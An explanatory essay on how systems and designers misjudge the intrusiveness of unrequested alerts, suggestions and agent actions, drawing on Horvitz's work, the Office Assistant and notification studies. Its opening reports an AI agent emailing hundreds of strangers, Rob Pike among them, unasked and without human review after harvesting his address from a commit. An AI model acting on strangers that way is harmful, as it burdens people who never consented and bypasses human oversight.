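# How AI systems misjudge how intrusive their own interventions feel

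## What makes an intervention intrusive, and how a misjudgment is measured

Many computer systems act on people without waiting for a request. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm, a phone lights up, a motion sensor tracks an older person's movements at home, or an AI assistant offers a suggestion or starts work by itself. Each of these acts burdens the person it affects, and the people who build or run the system have to guess how much. They often guess wrong. Researchers in human–computer interaction have studied this problem since the office software of the 1990s, and it has become more pressing with language-model agents, in which a model such as Claude or GPT operates a computer and works toward a goal with little supervision.

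On Christmas Day 2025 one such agent sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and belonged to AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage that gives several agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. The goal that week was to do random acts of kindness. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). The agent found Pike's address in a public code commit, wrote six paragraphs praising his career, and logged the act as complete. Pike replied publicly, with obscenities, that he could not remember when he had last been so angry. *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), AI Digest's page on the project's week, reports hundreds of such emails to developers and educators before two other programmers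 complained.

Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied to Willison that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that the reception had been "more negative than we would have predicted". Both remarks can be true, because Binksmith considered only the time spent reading a thank-you note, which is about a minute. Pike was angry about the money and equipment that go into AI, and about being thanked by a machine. The episode can't show how large the misjudgment was, since Binksmith acknowledged it only after the complaints and gave no number, and people who liked or deleted their email had little reason to post about it. But it does show that an estimate can be right about how much time an intervention takes and still miss the objections that matter more.

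### The parts of felt cost

An intervention is anything a system does to or for a person who has not asked for it at that moment: an alert, a suggestion, a question, a message, an action or continued monitoring. The recipient is the person who receives the intervention or is monitored, whether or not they chose the system. Felt intrusiveness is how intrusive or burdensome the recipient finds the intervention, as shown by what they report, how they behave or how much they would pay to avoid it. Estimated intrusiveness is a designer's, purchaser's, relative's or AI model's estimate of felt intrusiveness, whether stated openly or implied by the settings they choose.

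Lost attention is the easiest part of what makes an intervention feel intrusive to measure. *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) cites a measurement in which employees took 64 seconds on average to get back to work after dealing with new email. People can also lose privacy without being interrupted, as when a silent camera records them. Pike lost a little privacy when the agent emailed him, because it had searched for his address and the footer warned that all conversations with the system appear publicly online.

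How intrusive an intervention feels also depends on control, the recipient's sense of deciding what happens and when. Willison's own objection was mostly about control. He argued that humans should still decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and that AI Village had let its agents write to strangers with no human review. Fewer factual errors in the emails would not have resolved that objection.

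Unasked help also implies that the recipient needs help. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) had 761 American full-time workers imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help and others that it arrived unasked, from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. The workers then rated how far the helper threatened their view of themselves, for example by making them question their competence. The average rating was 2.37 for requested help from ChatGPT and 2.70 for unasked help. For Taylor, the ratings were 1.83 and 2.83. Unasked help was therefore more threatening from both helpers, and the difference was larger for the colleague.

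In a second experiment, 571 workers read about an invented PowerPoint assistant that either offered help and waited for a yes or delivered a finished draft. Asking first is a common remedy for intrusive software, but it did not measurably reduce the threat workers felt. They rated the threat 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft, compared with 2.47 for help they had requested. These differences are modest, and because the workers only imagined the help, the ratings don't capture lost working time.

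### When acting is worth the cost

An's survey *When Should the Agent Speak?* covers assistants that run all day on devices such as smart glasses. It organises the field around one rule: intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. This can be written as p × B > C, where p is the chance that the recipient wants the help, B is the benefit if they do, and C is the cost of interrupting them.

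Suppose B is 10 and the designer sets C at 2. The system should then act whenever p is above 0.2. But if the intrusion really feels like a 6 to the recipient, the right threshold is 0.6, and acting when p is between 0.2 and 0.6 makes the recipient worse off on average. At p = 0.4, the system calculates an expected gain of 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, while the recipient's expected result is 0.4 × 10 − 6 = −2. Checking the system's arithmetic would not reveal the error, because every step after the estimate of C is correct.

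The rule goes back to Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which discusses LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the system acts and whether the user wants the service. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the threshold is the value of p at which acting and not acting have the same expected utility. Let b be the gain from a wanted action and c the loss from an unwanted one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting then breaks even when p × b = (1 − p) × c, so the threshold is c / (b + c).

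The simpler rule is the special case in which the recipient bears C every time, even for welcome help. Then b is B − C, c is C, and the threshold is C / B. If welcome help takes no attention, the threshold is C / (B + C) instead. In the example above, a felt cost of 6 then gives a threshold of 0.375, where the simpler rule gives 0.6, so acting at p = 0.4 would be barely worthwhile. How often a system should speak therefore depends heavily on whether people resent being interrupted even by help they turn out to want, which is an empirical question.

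How much harm a mistake does also depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a user in a hurry loses more when wanted help fails to come, which lowers it. Mutlu's lecture slides give Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests the rest of a sentence in grey text, as an example where a wrong guess does almost no harm. The user just keeps typing, so the feature can guess freely.

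Few designers write down a value for C, but Horvitz argues that they assume one anyway, because setting a threshold directly, as a designer or user might, implies a set of utilities. A designer who lets an assistant speak whenever it is 20% sure of its welcome has treated the cost as no more than a fifth of the benefit. A default setting can therefore be used to estimate the assumed cost, but only as a ratio of C to B. An unwelcome intervention doesn't prove that anybody underestimated C, since the system may have overestimated p or the designer may have overestimated B.

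LookOut could also ask the user before acting. Horvitz assumed that an unwanted question typically does less harm than an unwanted action, so he gave asking its own utilities. This produced two thresholds: the program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. An unwanted question surely makes less work for the user than a wrong appointment that has to be undone, but Harari and Amir's second experiment suggests that the slight implied by the question is no smaller.

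### Finding out what recipients feel

The obvious way to measure how intrusive an intervention feels is to ask people. Ratings are easy to collect, but they shift with novelty, politeness and whether the person experienced the intervention or imagined it. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that joins group discussions. Participants gave it 3.57 for being "not intrusive" when it spoke up without asking, and 4.70 when it raised a hand first and waited for permission. The hand-raising part always came second, so the higher score may reflect people getting used to the agent.

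Behaviour is harder to fake than self-reports, but it is also harder to interpret. People may switch alerts off because they find them unbearable or merely useless, and may leave them on because they like them or never found the setting. Hudson, Kellogg and Erickson (2002) sampled the working days of corporate research managers and interviewed them about availability. The managers wanted to avoid interruptions but also valued them as useful. An on–off setting cannot record such mixed feelings.

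Asking what recipients would pay to avoid an intervention puts attention, privacy and annoyance on a single scale. But hardly anyone actually pays to avoid a single alert, so the answers are usually hypothetical, and a rich person can name a higher price than a poor person for the same annoyance.

An regards this as the main obstacle to progress. Researchers in mobile health can run micro-randomised trials, which randomly decide at each of many moments whether a person gets a prompt, and then check an outcome they have already validated. An argues that no comparable outcome exists for an assistant that might comment on anything, and that developers therefore have no agreed reward to train such a system on.

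### Bias, ranking and calibration

Even when we can measure well how intrusive an intervention feels, estimates of it can be wrong in several ways that need different corrections. Suppose designers rate the intrusiveness of three alerts at 2, 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and recipients rate them at 5, 6 and 7. The designers' estimates have a constant bias, which can be corrected by adding three points to each.

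Suppose instead that designers rate the intrusiveness of three alerts as 2, 4 and 6, while recipients rate the same alerts 6, 4 and 2. The designers' average is correct, but their estimates are worse than useless, because a designer who uses them to remove the most intrusive alert will remove the least intrusive one. Raising or lowering all the estimates by the same amount won't fix this ranking error.

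Calibration applies to estimates expressed as probabilities. Among all the interventions that a system gives a 20% chance of being unwelcome, about 20% should turn out unwelcome if the system is well calibrated at that level. If half do, the system's estimate is far too low.

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which comes from meteorology. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the intervention was unwelcome and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose 4 of 10 interventions are unwelcome. A forecast of 10% for each one is off by 0.9 four times and by 0.1 six times, so its score is (4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.33. A forecast of 40% for each one scores (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24.

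The 40% forecast is perfectly calibrated, and it is still no help in deciding which four interventions to hold back. Now imagine a system that gives 70% to each of the four unwelcome ones and 20% to each of the other six. Its score is 0.06, much the best so far, although its calibration is off: every one of the 70% cases was unwelcome and none of the 20% cases was. The Brier score mixes the two virtues together, so a good test reports ranking and calibration separately as well. (It also needs far more than ten interventions, since with so few a forecaster can look well calibrated by luck.)

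### Two grades of evidence

A study that records both what initiators expected and what recipients experienced shows the gap between the two directly. It can also show which initiators were wrong, and by how much, if it matches each one with their own recipient. Comparing separate groups shows only that the averages differ.

Much of the research on intrusive technology measures only how recipients react. That is enough to establish a burden, but showing that someone misjudged it also requires their estimate of the burden, which usually has to be inferred from a default setting or a designer's stated purpose. That inference can fail, since a hospital may know that its nurses hate an alarm and keep it because the death it might prevent outweighs the annoyance. Harari and Amir's experiments have this limitation. They show that unsolicited help feels bad to recipients, but leave open whether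 the people who build assistants already know it.

Tests of AI models can reach the stronger grade if they compare a model's choices with the judgments of the people it addresses. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) does this for the timing of remarks in group chats, using participants' own views of when a given remark should come. But a model's choice to speak shows only that its estimates passed some threshold. A tester has to ask the model for a number to learn how intrusive it expected the remark to be.

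### How well people do it

*Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, by Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, starts from the observation that a person who wants someone's attention can normally tell at a glance how interruptible the other is, while computers mostly cannot. The person interrupting also has to predict what the approach will mean to the other person, and social psychologists have found that people do this poorly, with errors in both directions.

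People who initiate contact can underestimate how much the recipient will appreciate it. In *The surprise of reaching out* (2023), Liu and colleagues had students write a short note to a friend on campus with whom they had lost touch, and predict how much the friend would appreciate it. The experimenters delivered the notes and asked the friends how much they appreciated them. According to Simply Psychology's summary of the paper, *The Surprise of Reaching Out*, there were 54 pairs; the writers predicted 5.57 on the appreciation scale and the friends reported 6.17. This is evidence of the stronger grade because it uses real messages and matched pairs, though many people dropped out of the field experiments, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked their notes.

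In an online version, 201 people imagined the contact from one side or the other. Those who imagined reaching out predicted 4.36 on a seven-point scale, and those who imagined hearing from an acquaintance reported 4.81. Clearer Thinking's *Report #7* (2023) repeated this experiment with 742 people and got 4.46 and 4.77, a small but reliable difference. The report also gives an alternative explanation: people may think of an acquaintance they would love to hear from, and doubt that the feeling is mutual. This explanation is less plausible for the field experiment, because the friend who rated the note was the one who received it.

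Liu and colleagues think surprise explains part of the gap. Recipients focus on the pleasant surprise of hearing from someone, while initiators leave it out of their forecast, and the underestimate grows when the two are not close. This finding doesn't support what AI Village did, because the participants had friends and pleasant acquaintances in mind and the sender was always a person. Surprise probably amplifies whatever the recipient already feels about the sender, and Pike did not have warm feelings about AI companies.

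Recipients of work email overestimate how much the sender wants a quick answer. Giurge and Bohns ran eight experiments with 4,004 participants in all, and fixed their analysis plans in advance. They randomly assigned each participant to think as a sender or a receiver (one experiment also had neutral observers). In the first experiment, public employees in Spain recalled non-urgent emails from outside working hours. Receivers rated the sender's wish for a quick answer at 3.64 on a seven-point scale, while senders rated their own at 2.63. The same gap appeared in every experiment, though in the last one only for email sent outside working hours.

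It is less certain that senders also underrate the stress they cause. In an experiment with 449 full-time employees, receivers rated the stress of getting a non-urgent email at 2.71, while senders predicted 2.35. In the next experiment, with 852 participants, there was no reliable difference. None of these senders and receivers were real pairs, so the results compare averages for the two roles and can't show whether a particular sender misjudged a particular colleague.

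That last experiment also tested a remedy. Half the participants read that the email ended with a line saying the matter was not urgent and could wait. For email outside working hours, the line lowered receivers' estimate of the sender's expectations from 3.82 to 2.97, close to the senders' own 2.82. Every participant already knew from the instructions that the email was not urgent, so the line helped because it came from the sender. Some of the burden a recipient feels therefore comes from what they believe the sender wants, and a designer who looks only at an alert's content will miss it.

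Agreement is an especially poor measure of welcome when the intervention is a request. Bohns's 2016 review *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* covers experiments in which participants asked more than 14,000 strangers for something. The askers underestimated how many would agree, by 48% on average, because they failed to appreciate how awkward it is to say no. *Why “Yes” Is More Powerful Than “No”*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a variant in which participants asked strangers to deface a library book. Strangers were as likely to do it for nothing as for a dollar, but askers who could offer the dollar felt more comfortable and predicted more accurately. People agree to things they would rather not do, and the person asking doesn't see the pressure. If the same is true of software, the rate at which users accept an assistant's suggestions will overstate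 how much they like being asked.

The error reverses when people make the request in writing. *Ask in person* reports experiments in which people who asked strangers face to face again expected too few to comply, while people who asked by email expected too many. The proposed explanation is that requesters know their own intentions are good and so fail to foresee that a stranger will be suspicious of the message. An agent that emails strangers is in the same position as the people who asked by email, and a human designer who judges its requests by experience of asking face to face will tend to expect too many people to comply.

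## Microsoft's attempts to put a price on interruption

In 1993 a group at Microsoft Research began Lumière, a project to build software that would estimate whether a user wanted help. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe its prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel in *The Lumière Project*. The group first tested whether people could make this estimate. They gave Excel users a set of tasks. Experts in another room could see a user's screen but didn't know the tasks. The experts typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system.

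The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but were usually unsure. Bad advice set users back because they read it carefully and often tried the features it mentioned. The experts thought this activity confirmed their guesses, so they gave more advice based on the same mistakes. With practice, they offered less advice and worded it conditionally. Software that counts followed advice as a success would make the same error.

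The study also showed which clues the experts relied on: hunting through menus, a sudden pause, an undo command, or a dialog box that the user opens and immediately closes. The group built such clues into a Bayesian network, which links hidden variables to observable ones by probabilities. A pause makes it more likely that the user wants help, but people also pause when distracted, so the network accounts for both causes, along with the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task. It also gives older clues less weight.

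From all this the prototype calculated a probability for each of about 40 problems the user might have, and a separate probability that the user would like help at that moment. When the second probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion. The window had a slider, which the group called a "volume control", for raising or lowering the threshold. With it, the user set how much an unwelcome offer should count, which the software did not estimate. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and disappeared, and the offer didn't return until the likely topics changed.

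### What reached Office 97

The Office Assistant shipped in January 1997 as an animated character, by default the paperclip that became known as Clippy. Horvitz and colleagues list how it differed from their research prototype. It covered thousands of user goals in each program, but with shallower models. It kept no lasting profile of the user and ignored the user's level of skill. It considered only a few recent, simple actions, and when someone typed a question, it ignored what they had just been doing. The Office team also left out the part that decided when to offer help, so the Bayesian inference produced suggestions only when a user asked for them.

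Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*, his undated web page about the research, that Clippy's unrequested appearances came from a fairly simple set of rules the Office team added to bring the character forward with tips. The researchers worried when they heard the plan, because they expected the tips to distract people. So Clippy's interruptions are not evidence that Bayesian inference misread users. Microsoft encouraged that reading by advertising an assistant that anticipated needs, but Horvitz was already playing this down when Salon (1997) interviewed him, describing a program that used probabilities attached to keywords to guess what users were asking about.

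Steven Sinofsky, a manager on the Office team, remembers it differently in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. He writes that deciding when the Assistant should appear was the hardest part, and that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands. He was also hurt by a later interview in which the Microsoft researcher blamed the failure on Office using too little of the technology. But his description of the most notorious tip fits a simple rule. The Assistant offered help with a letter when someone started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return.

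The original design might not have saved the product. Neither the Lumière paper nor Horvitz's page reports a trial of how ordinary users felt about the prototype's pop-ups after weeks of use.

### Why users disliked the Assistant

Sinofsky's memoir is a rare record of what the designers expected. The team thought the letter tip would be acceptable because Word already advertised the same feature in a yellow bar across the top of the screen. They apparently assumed that an offer from an animated character would bother people about as little as a line of text. Sinofsky now calls the tip "the mistake". It also offered little benefit, since people who accepted got a very complicated form full of options that mostly went unused.

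The Lumière paper distinguishes a user's goal, which is the task at hand, from a need, which is help that would make the task quicker or easier. When a user types "Dear" and a name, it is almost certain that they are writing a letter, but there is very little evidence of what help, if any, they need. A student interviewed for The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* (2005) objected that he had "learned how to write letters in grade two".

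That article summarises the best direct evidence, a Stanford thesis by Luke Swartz, who interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen characters. He considered the letter tip the Assistant's main fault, and argued that such characters should follow ordinary etiquette and let people feel in control. The abstract of Swartz's *Why People Hate the Paperclip* adds that labels, appearance and habits such as telling jokes also affected people's responses. Bad timing was therefore one cause among several. A column from the period, *feature creature*, blamed software that presumes to know what people want. Its example was Word turning a document into an outline unasked, which involved no on-screen character.

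Swartz found some users who thought the Assistant helpful or entertaining, and Microsoft's Office team wrote in a blog post, *More about learning from the past*, that fan letters were still arriving years after reviewers had panned it. None of these sources gives the number of people who liked or disliked it. Its later fame doesn't settle the question either, because Clippy memes are an ideal vehicle for criticising today's assistants, as Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Intelligent Failures*. But people did dislike it at the time. Nass, a Stanford professor whose research had inspired the character, recalls in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that Microsoft asked him in 1998 for evidence that it could be improved.

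Sinofsky says the team did more intensive usability research on the Assistant than on any earlier feature, and that participants often praised it. Technical users were more hostile. Some wanted to turn it off at once, and others said it wasn't for them but might suit somebody else. One likely reason the problem didn't show up in testing is that people in a laboratory session are meeting the character for the first time and have no work of their own to finish, so their reactions don't show how the tenth offer of help with a letter will feel.

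### Making a badly timed action cheaper

Horvitz's 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which software and user can each take the lead, lists poor timing and neglect of the downsides of acting among the main problems with interface agents. Several of its twelve principles concern timing, such as delaying an action until it will distract the user less. Others are meant to limit the trouble caused by inevitable mistakes. Users should be able to dismiss a service easily, an ignored offer should time out, and a system that is unsure what the user wants should do less.

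For example, when LookOut, the calendar assistant in that paper, couldn't find a definite time in an email, it opened the relevant week and let the user choose. If the user didn't answer its question, it waited, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The length of the wait depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want the service.

Horvitz's group also measured when help was welcome by timing how long several users read a message before opening the calendar themselves. Users waited longer with longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut used this relationship to decide how long to delay its offers. It could keep learning from each user's behaviour when to offer help and which emails called for the calendar. But it had no way of learning how much users minded unwanted help. The costs and benefits it used were defaults unless the user typed in other values.

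### Pricing each moment

Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, tried to fill that gap by asking people for prices. Their method works in four steps:

1. Software logs a person's computer activity and calendar while a microphone and a camera detect conversation and where the person is looking. A second camera films over the person's shoulder.
2. The person watches the film and marks when the cost of interrupting them was low, medium or high. For each level they state how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption, such as a phone call or a silent alert. (They can also mark costs directly on a sliding scale.)
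3. The software cuts the recording into two-second pieces, and a Bayesian network learns to predict the marked level from the logged activity.
4. In use, the network gives a probability for each level, and the system averages the prices using those probabilities as weights.

The result is the expected cost of interruption, or ECI:

ECI(D) = Σⱼ p(Iⱼ | E) × u(D, Iⱼ)

Here D is the kind of interruption, Iⱼ is one of the levels, E is the evidence from the computer and sensors, and u is the stated price.

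Suppose someone would pay $1 to avoid a phone call when the cost of interrupting them is low, $4 when it is medium and $10 when it is high. The network assigns these levels probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The expected cost of a call is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = $3.70. If the same person would pay $0.10, $0.50 and $2 to avoid a silent alert, its expected cost is $0.60. A message worth $2 to the recipient should therefore arrive as an alert. A system that used only the most likely level would price the call at $1 and put it through.

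Horvitz and Apacible tested personal models for two people, using about five hours of recordings for each. The first person's model picked the right level 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common level. The second person's model was right 64% of the time, compared with 37%. Models using only computer activity were right 64% and 60% of the time, so adding the calendar, camera and microphone helped the first person's model more than the second's.

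The models didn't transfer from one person to another. The first person's model was right 28% of the time about the second person, and the second person's model was right 32% of the time about the first, both worse than always guessing the most common level. A combined model trained on three people reached 55% and 66% for the same two, but its training data included both of them, so that result is weak evidence of how well it would work for someone new.

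Even the personal scores probably overstate how accurate predictions for a new day would be, because Horvitz and Apacible picked the test pieces at random from the same sessions as the training pieces. The first person's 9,384 pieces contain only 202 changes of level, so a level lasted about a minute and a half on average, and most test pieces had near-identical neighbours in the training data.

### How well onlookers judge

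Fogarty and colleagues put cameras and microphones in the offices of four university administrators and recorded 602 hours of work. About twice an hour, at random times, a computer asked the administrator to rate aloud how interruptible they were at that moment, from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). The administrators were present for 672 of these prompts. In 54 cases they heard the question but didn't reply within 30 seconds, mostly because they were on the phone or had a visitor, and the researchers counted these as 5s. In all, 32% of the ratings were 5s.

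Fogarty and colleagues then showed 40 other people clips of the 15 or 30 seconds before a prompt. The observers imagined walking into the office and estimated the rating given at that prompt. They matched it exactly 30.7% of the time, compared with 29.4% for always answering 5. They did better at separating 5s from all other ratings, getting 76.9% correct against a baseline of 70.6%. Longer clips didn't improve accuracy, and more confident observers were no more accurate.

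Observers rated the worker as more interruptible than the worker had said in 50.5% of cases, and as less interruptible in only 18.7%. The scale explains part of this gap. Workers most often answered 5, the least interruptible rating, so any wrong guess about those answers had to be too low. But random ratings would have produced roughly 48% and 32%, so the scale alone doesn't explain the imbalance. Fogarty and colleagues suggest self-interest as a possible reason, since people who want to interrupt may tend to see the other person as available.

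The best statistical model separated the 5s from the rest with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the observers and a baseline of 68%. It relied on notes by people who watched the recordings and marked what sensors would have detected, such as talking, phone use or typing. A model that used only whether anybody was talking reached 75.9%. When the researchers replaced the notes on talking with software that detected silence through a microphone, and kept the notes on phone, keyboard and mouse use, accuracy was 76.9%, the same as the observers'.

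The comparison somewhat favored the models, which had trained on hundreds of ratings from the same four workers, while the observers did not know the workers. A colleague who knew their habits might have done better. Later work suggests that the models' success was not peculiar to those four offices. Fogarty, Hudson and Lai (2004) found that real sensors were accurate enough to support such models, and the abstract of Fogarty's talk *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* reports that an ordinary laptop with no added sensors could beat human observers at identifying the moments rated 5.

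If onlookers judge this badly, matching human performance is a low standard for a machine. It also means designers can't find out how intrusive an alert is by watching users or asking colleagues to rate recordings, because the estimates will probably be too low. People get by in real offices because they can change course after the first glance. A visitor who sees someone avoid eye contact and keep typing can still back away, but an alert with a chime takes the person's attention before they can show that they're busy.

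### Whether a stated price is a felt cost

Horvitz and Apacible's accuracy figures measure how well the network recovered the levels that people had marked, not whether the prices people stated were right. If someone states half the true cost of each interruption, the network's expected cost will also be half the true cost, even if it identifies every level perfectly.

Horvitz and Apacible found that people were comfortable putting hypothetical dollar values on interruptions, but this doesn't show that the values were accurate. People may also fail to notice how much an interruption disrupts them. Fogarty and colleagues cite experiments in which an instant-message notification disrupted people's work even when they ignored it, and someone who remembers ignoring an alert may well price it at zero. To test the prices, researchers could interrupt people at random moments and compare the prices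 they gave earlier with slower work, later complaints or actual payments.

In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible describe a later system that occasionally asked people during training how interruptible they were. This avoids the errors of judging from a film afterwards, but each question is itself an interruption, and people still report their availability rather than put a price on being interrupted.

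The formula bases the price only on the kind of interruption and the person's current level, so a tenth alert costs the same as the first, and an alert from a stranger costs the same as one from a friend. It also assigns no price to the camera and microphone that feed the estimate, although some people would surely pay to have them removed.

Better prices might not have helped the Office Assistant either. A product team can use an estimate of interruption cost to decide when not to interrupt, but it still has to decide what appears on the screen, what happens after a "Yes" and whether to use the estimate at all. It also has to decide what counts as a separate kind of interruption. The Office designers treated the yellow bar and the talking paperclip as much the same, and they would not have discovered their mistake by asking users for a single price covering both.

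## Phone notifications

Phone notifications come from many apps, and the company behind each app sees only its own messages, while the recipient gets them all. The Office Assistant's interruptions all came from one company, which could at least have counted them.

A 2014 field study by Pielot, Church and de Oliveira found that people received more than sixty phone notifications a day on average. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues cite this count in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), along with other studies from the period which found that people typically attend to a notification within minutes. Sixty a day is one every 16 minutes of a 16-hour waking day. If each took 64 seconds to recover from, as new emails did in the measurement that Giurge and Bohns cite, the total would be just over an hour. The real figure is probably lower, since people can dismiss many notifications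 at a glance. But a company whose app sends two a day would see only its own share of that time, about two minutes at most.

### How modest numbers add up

Sixty notifications can be too many even if each would be worth the interruption on its own, because each one can make the others more burdensome, for example by breaking up the quiet stretches between them or by burying the ones that matter. If the burden of each notification were fixed, sixty that were individually worth the interruption would also be worth it together.

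Suppose each message is worth 10 cents to the recipient, and costs a quarter of a cent for every notification that arrives that day, itself included. With N notifications the recipient gains 10N cents and loses 0.25N² cents. Suppose also that every app sends two messages a day:

- With 10 apps, the 20 messages are worth $2 and cost $1, so the recipient comes out $1 ahead. No other number of messages does better.
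- With 20 apps, the 40 messages are worth $4 and cost $4.
- With 30 apps, the 60 messages are worth $6 and cost $9.

Each app still sends only two messages. A company that tested its two messages on people who received no others would estimate the cost at half a cent per message, but on a phone with 30 apps, each message costs 15 cents.

Better measurement would not fully solve this, because a company can estimate the cost of its own messages correctly and still make the wrong decision. Suppose a phone already receives 30 messages a day from 15 companies, and a sixteenth correctly estimates that its two messages will cost the recipient 8 cents each. They are worth 10 cents each, so the company sends them and counts a gain of 4 cents. But they also add half a cent to the cost of each of the other 30 messages, or 15 cents in total, which leaves the recipient 11 cents worse off. Somebody has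 to look at the total cost of all the messages, as hospitals must with alarms from many devices.

These numbers are invented, and the rising cost is an assumption that is not part of Horvitz and Apacible's formula. One way to test this assumption is to deliver the same notifications on a different schedule and see whether people mind them less.

### The batching experiment

Fitz and colleagues ran such a test with smartphone owners in India, whom they recruited in March 2017 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The 237 people who completed the study were 30 years old on average; 19% were women, and 85% had jobs, most often in information technology. For a week they all received notifications as usual and filled in a survey every evening.

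The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four notification schedules for the next two weeks: usual delivery, hourly batches, three batches a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or no notifications. An Android app enforced the schedule. People in every group could still open any app to check for new messages, so the experiment changed only the alerts.

The table shows average daily ratings on seven-point scales. The numbers in brackets are Cohen's d, the difference from usual delivery divided by the typical spread of ratings between people. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect.

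| Daily rating | Usual delivery | Three batches | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.32 (−0.48) | 2.07 (−0.74) |
| In control of the phone | 3.79 | 4.65 (0.58) | 4.03 (0.15) |
| Easy to concentrate | 4.55 | 5.18 (0.54) | 4.83 (0.23) |
| Productive | 4.37 | 4.94 (0.52) | 4.50 (0.10) |
| Good mood | 5.42 | 5.83 (0.49) | 5.35 (−0.07) |
| Stressed | 2.81 | 2.42 (−0.40) | 2.94 (0.12) |
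| Anxious | 2.68 | 2.89 (0.19) | 3.17 (0.41) |
| Missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.62 (0.68) | 3.47 (0.53) |

With three batches, every difference in the table except anxiety was statistically reliable. People in that group also unlocked their phones less, an average of 37 times compared with 57. The results show higher productivity with batching, although the paper's abstract mistakenly lists "lower productivity" among its effects. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other reliable effect. The burden therefore seems to depend on how notifications are spread over the day as well as how many there are, though once an hour may still be too often.

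Fitz and colleagues compared three schedules with usual delivery on 28 measures and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so a few of the differences may be due to chance. They also left out 108 people who started but answered too few surveys, although participants were no more likely to drop out under the new schedules than under the usual one. The study lasted only two weeks, so novelty may have affected the results.

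When the researchers asked participants several weeks later what benefits they had noticed, the participants reported none of those that appear in their daily ratings. Daily ratings of distraction also hardly differed between the groups, even though ratings of concentration did. Fitz and colleagues suggest that people on the usual schedule may have grown so used to distraction that they no longer notice it. Participants also received far more notifications than they estimated, and wanted about half as many as their estimate. The companies that send notifications may therefore underestimate the burden even if they ask recipients, who have lost track of it too.

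### Why silence was no relief

People who got no notifications felt the least interrupted. They also had the worst average ratings for stress, anxiety and mood, though only the rise in anxiety was reliable. That rise was larger on a longer weekly questionnaire (d = 0.56). A designer who measured only interruption would have chosen this schedule.

Fitz and colleagues attribute the anxiety to fear of missing out. Alerts interrupt people, but when none arrive, people can normally assume that nothing needs their attention. Without alerts, they have to check or wonder. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who got three batches felt at least as strongly that they were missing important notifications, but were not reliably more anxious than people on the usual schedule. Perhaps knowing when the next batch was due helped them.

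Lack of control probably mattered too, since the app didn't let participants change their settings. In an earlier study by Kushlev and colleagues, people silenced their own phones and could turn the sound back on, and their attention improved. Fitz and colleagues take the contrast as a warning against imposing restrictions on people for their own good.

The experiment also did not change other people's expectations. Fitz and colleagues cite a study in which 30 volunteers turned off their notifications for a day. The volunteers felt less distracted and more productive, but some became anxious because they could not respond as quickly as others expected. Some of that worry may be misplaced, as it was for recipients of work email in Giurge and Bohns's experiments.

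Iqbal and Horvitz found a similar ambivalence in office workers, who recognised that email alerts disrupted them but kept the alerts on because they valued knowing what had arrived. That can be a sensible choice if the benefit outweighs the disruption, so an alert that people leave on may still disrupt them a lot.

### What people switch off

Many people annoyed by news alerts have turned them off. The *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025* (Newman, Ross Arguedas and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 97,000 online news consumers in 48 markets. Of the respondents asked about alerts, 79% received none in an average week, a figure that includes people who never installed a news app. *Smartphone Users Increasingly Reject News Alerts* (Media Confidential, 2025) adds that 43% of those who received none had actively disabled them. That is about a third of everyone asked (0.79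 × 0.43 = 0.34), considerably more than the 21% who regularly use mobile alerts to get to the news (*What we learned from Digital News Report 2025*, The Fix, 2025).

People said they switched alerts off because there were too many or they weren't useful, and EnterpriseAM's *How much news is too much news?* reports that some found the content distressing. A publisher can reduce the volume by sending fewer alerts, but even one well-timed alert a day about a war may be more than some readers want.

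It is less clear that publishers misjudged any of this. Newman, who led the research, told Media Confidential that publishers "walk a tightrope" and that most limit their daily alerts and follow strict criteria for type and timing. According to the same article, users feel overwhelmed by the combined notifications from publishers, news aggregators, sports apps, calendars, messaging groups and social media. A publisher that limits itself to a few alerts a day cannot control the rest, and an overwhelmed reader may turn off the publisher's alerts along with the others.

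### What opening rates leave out

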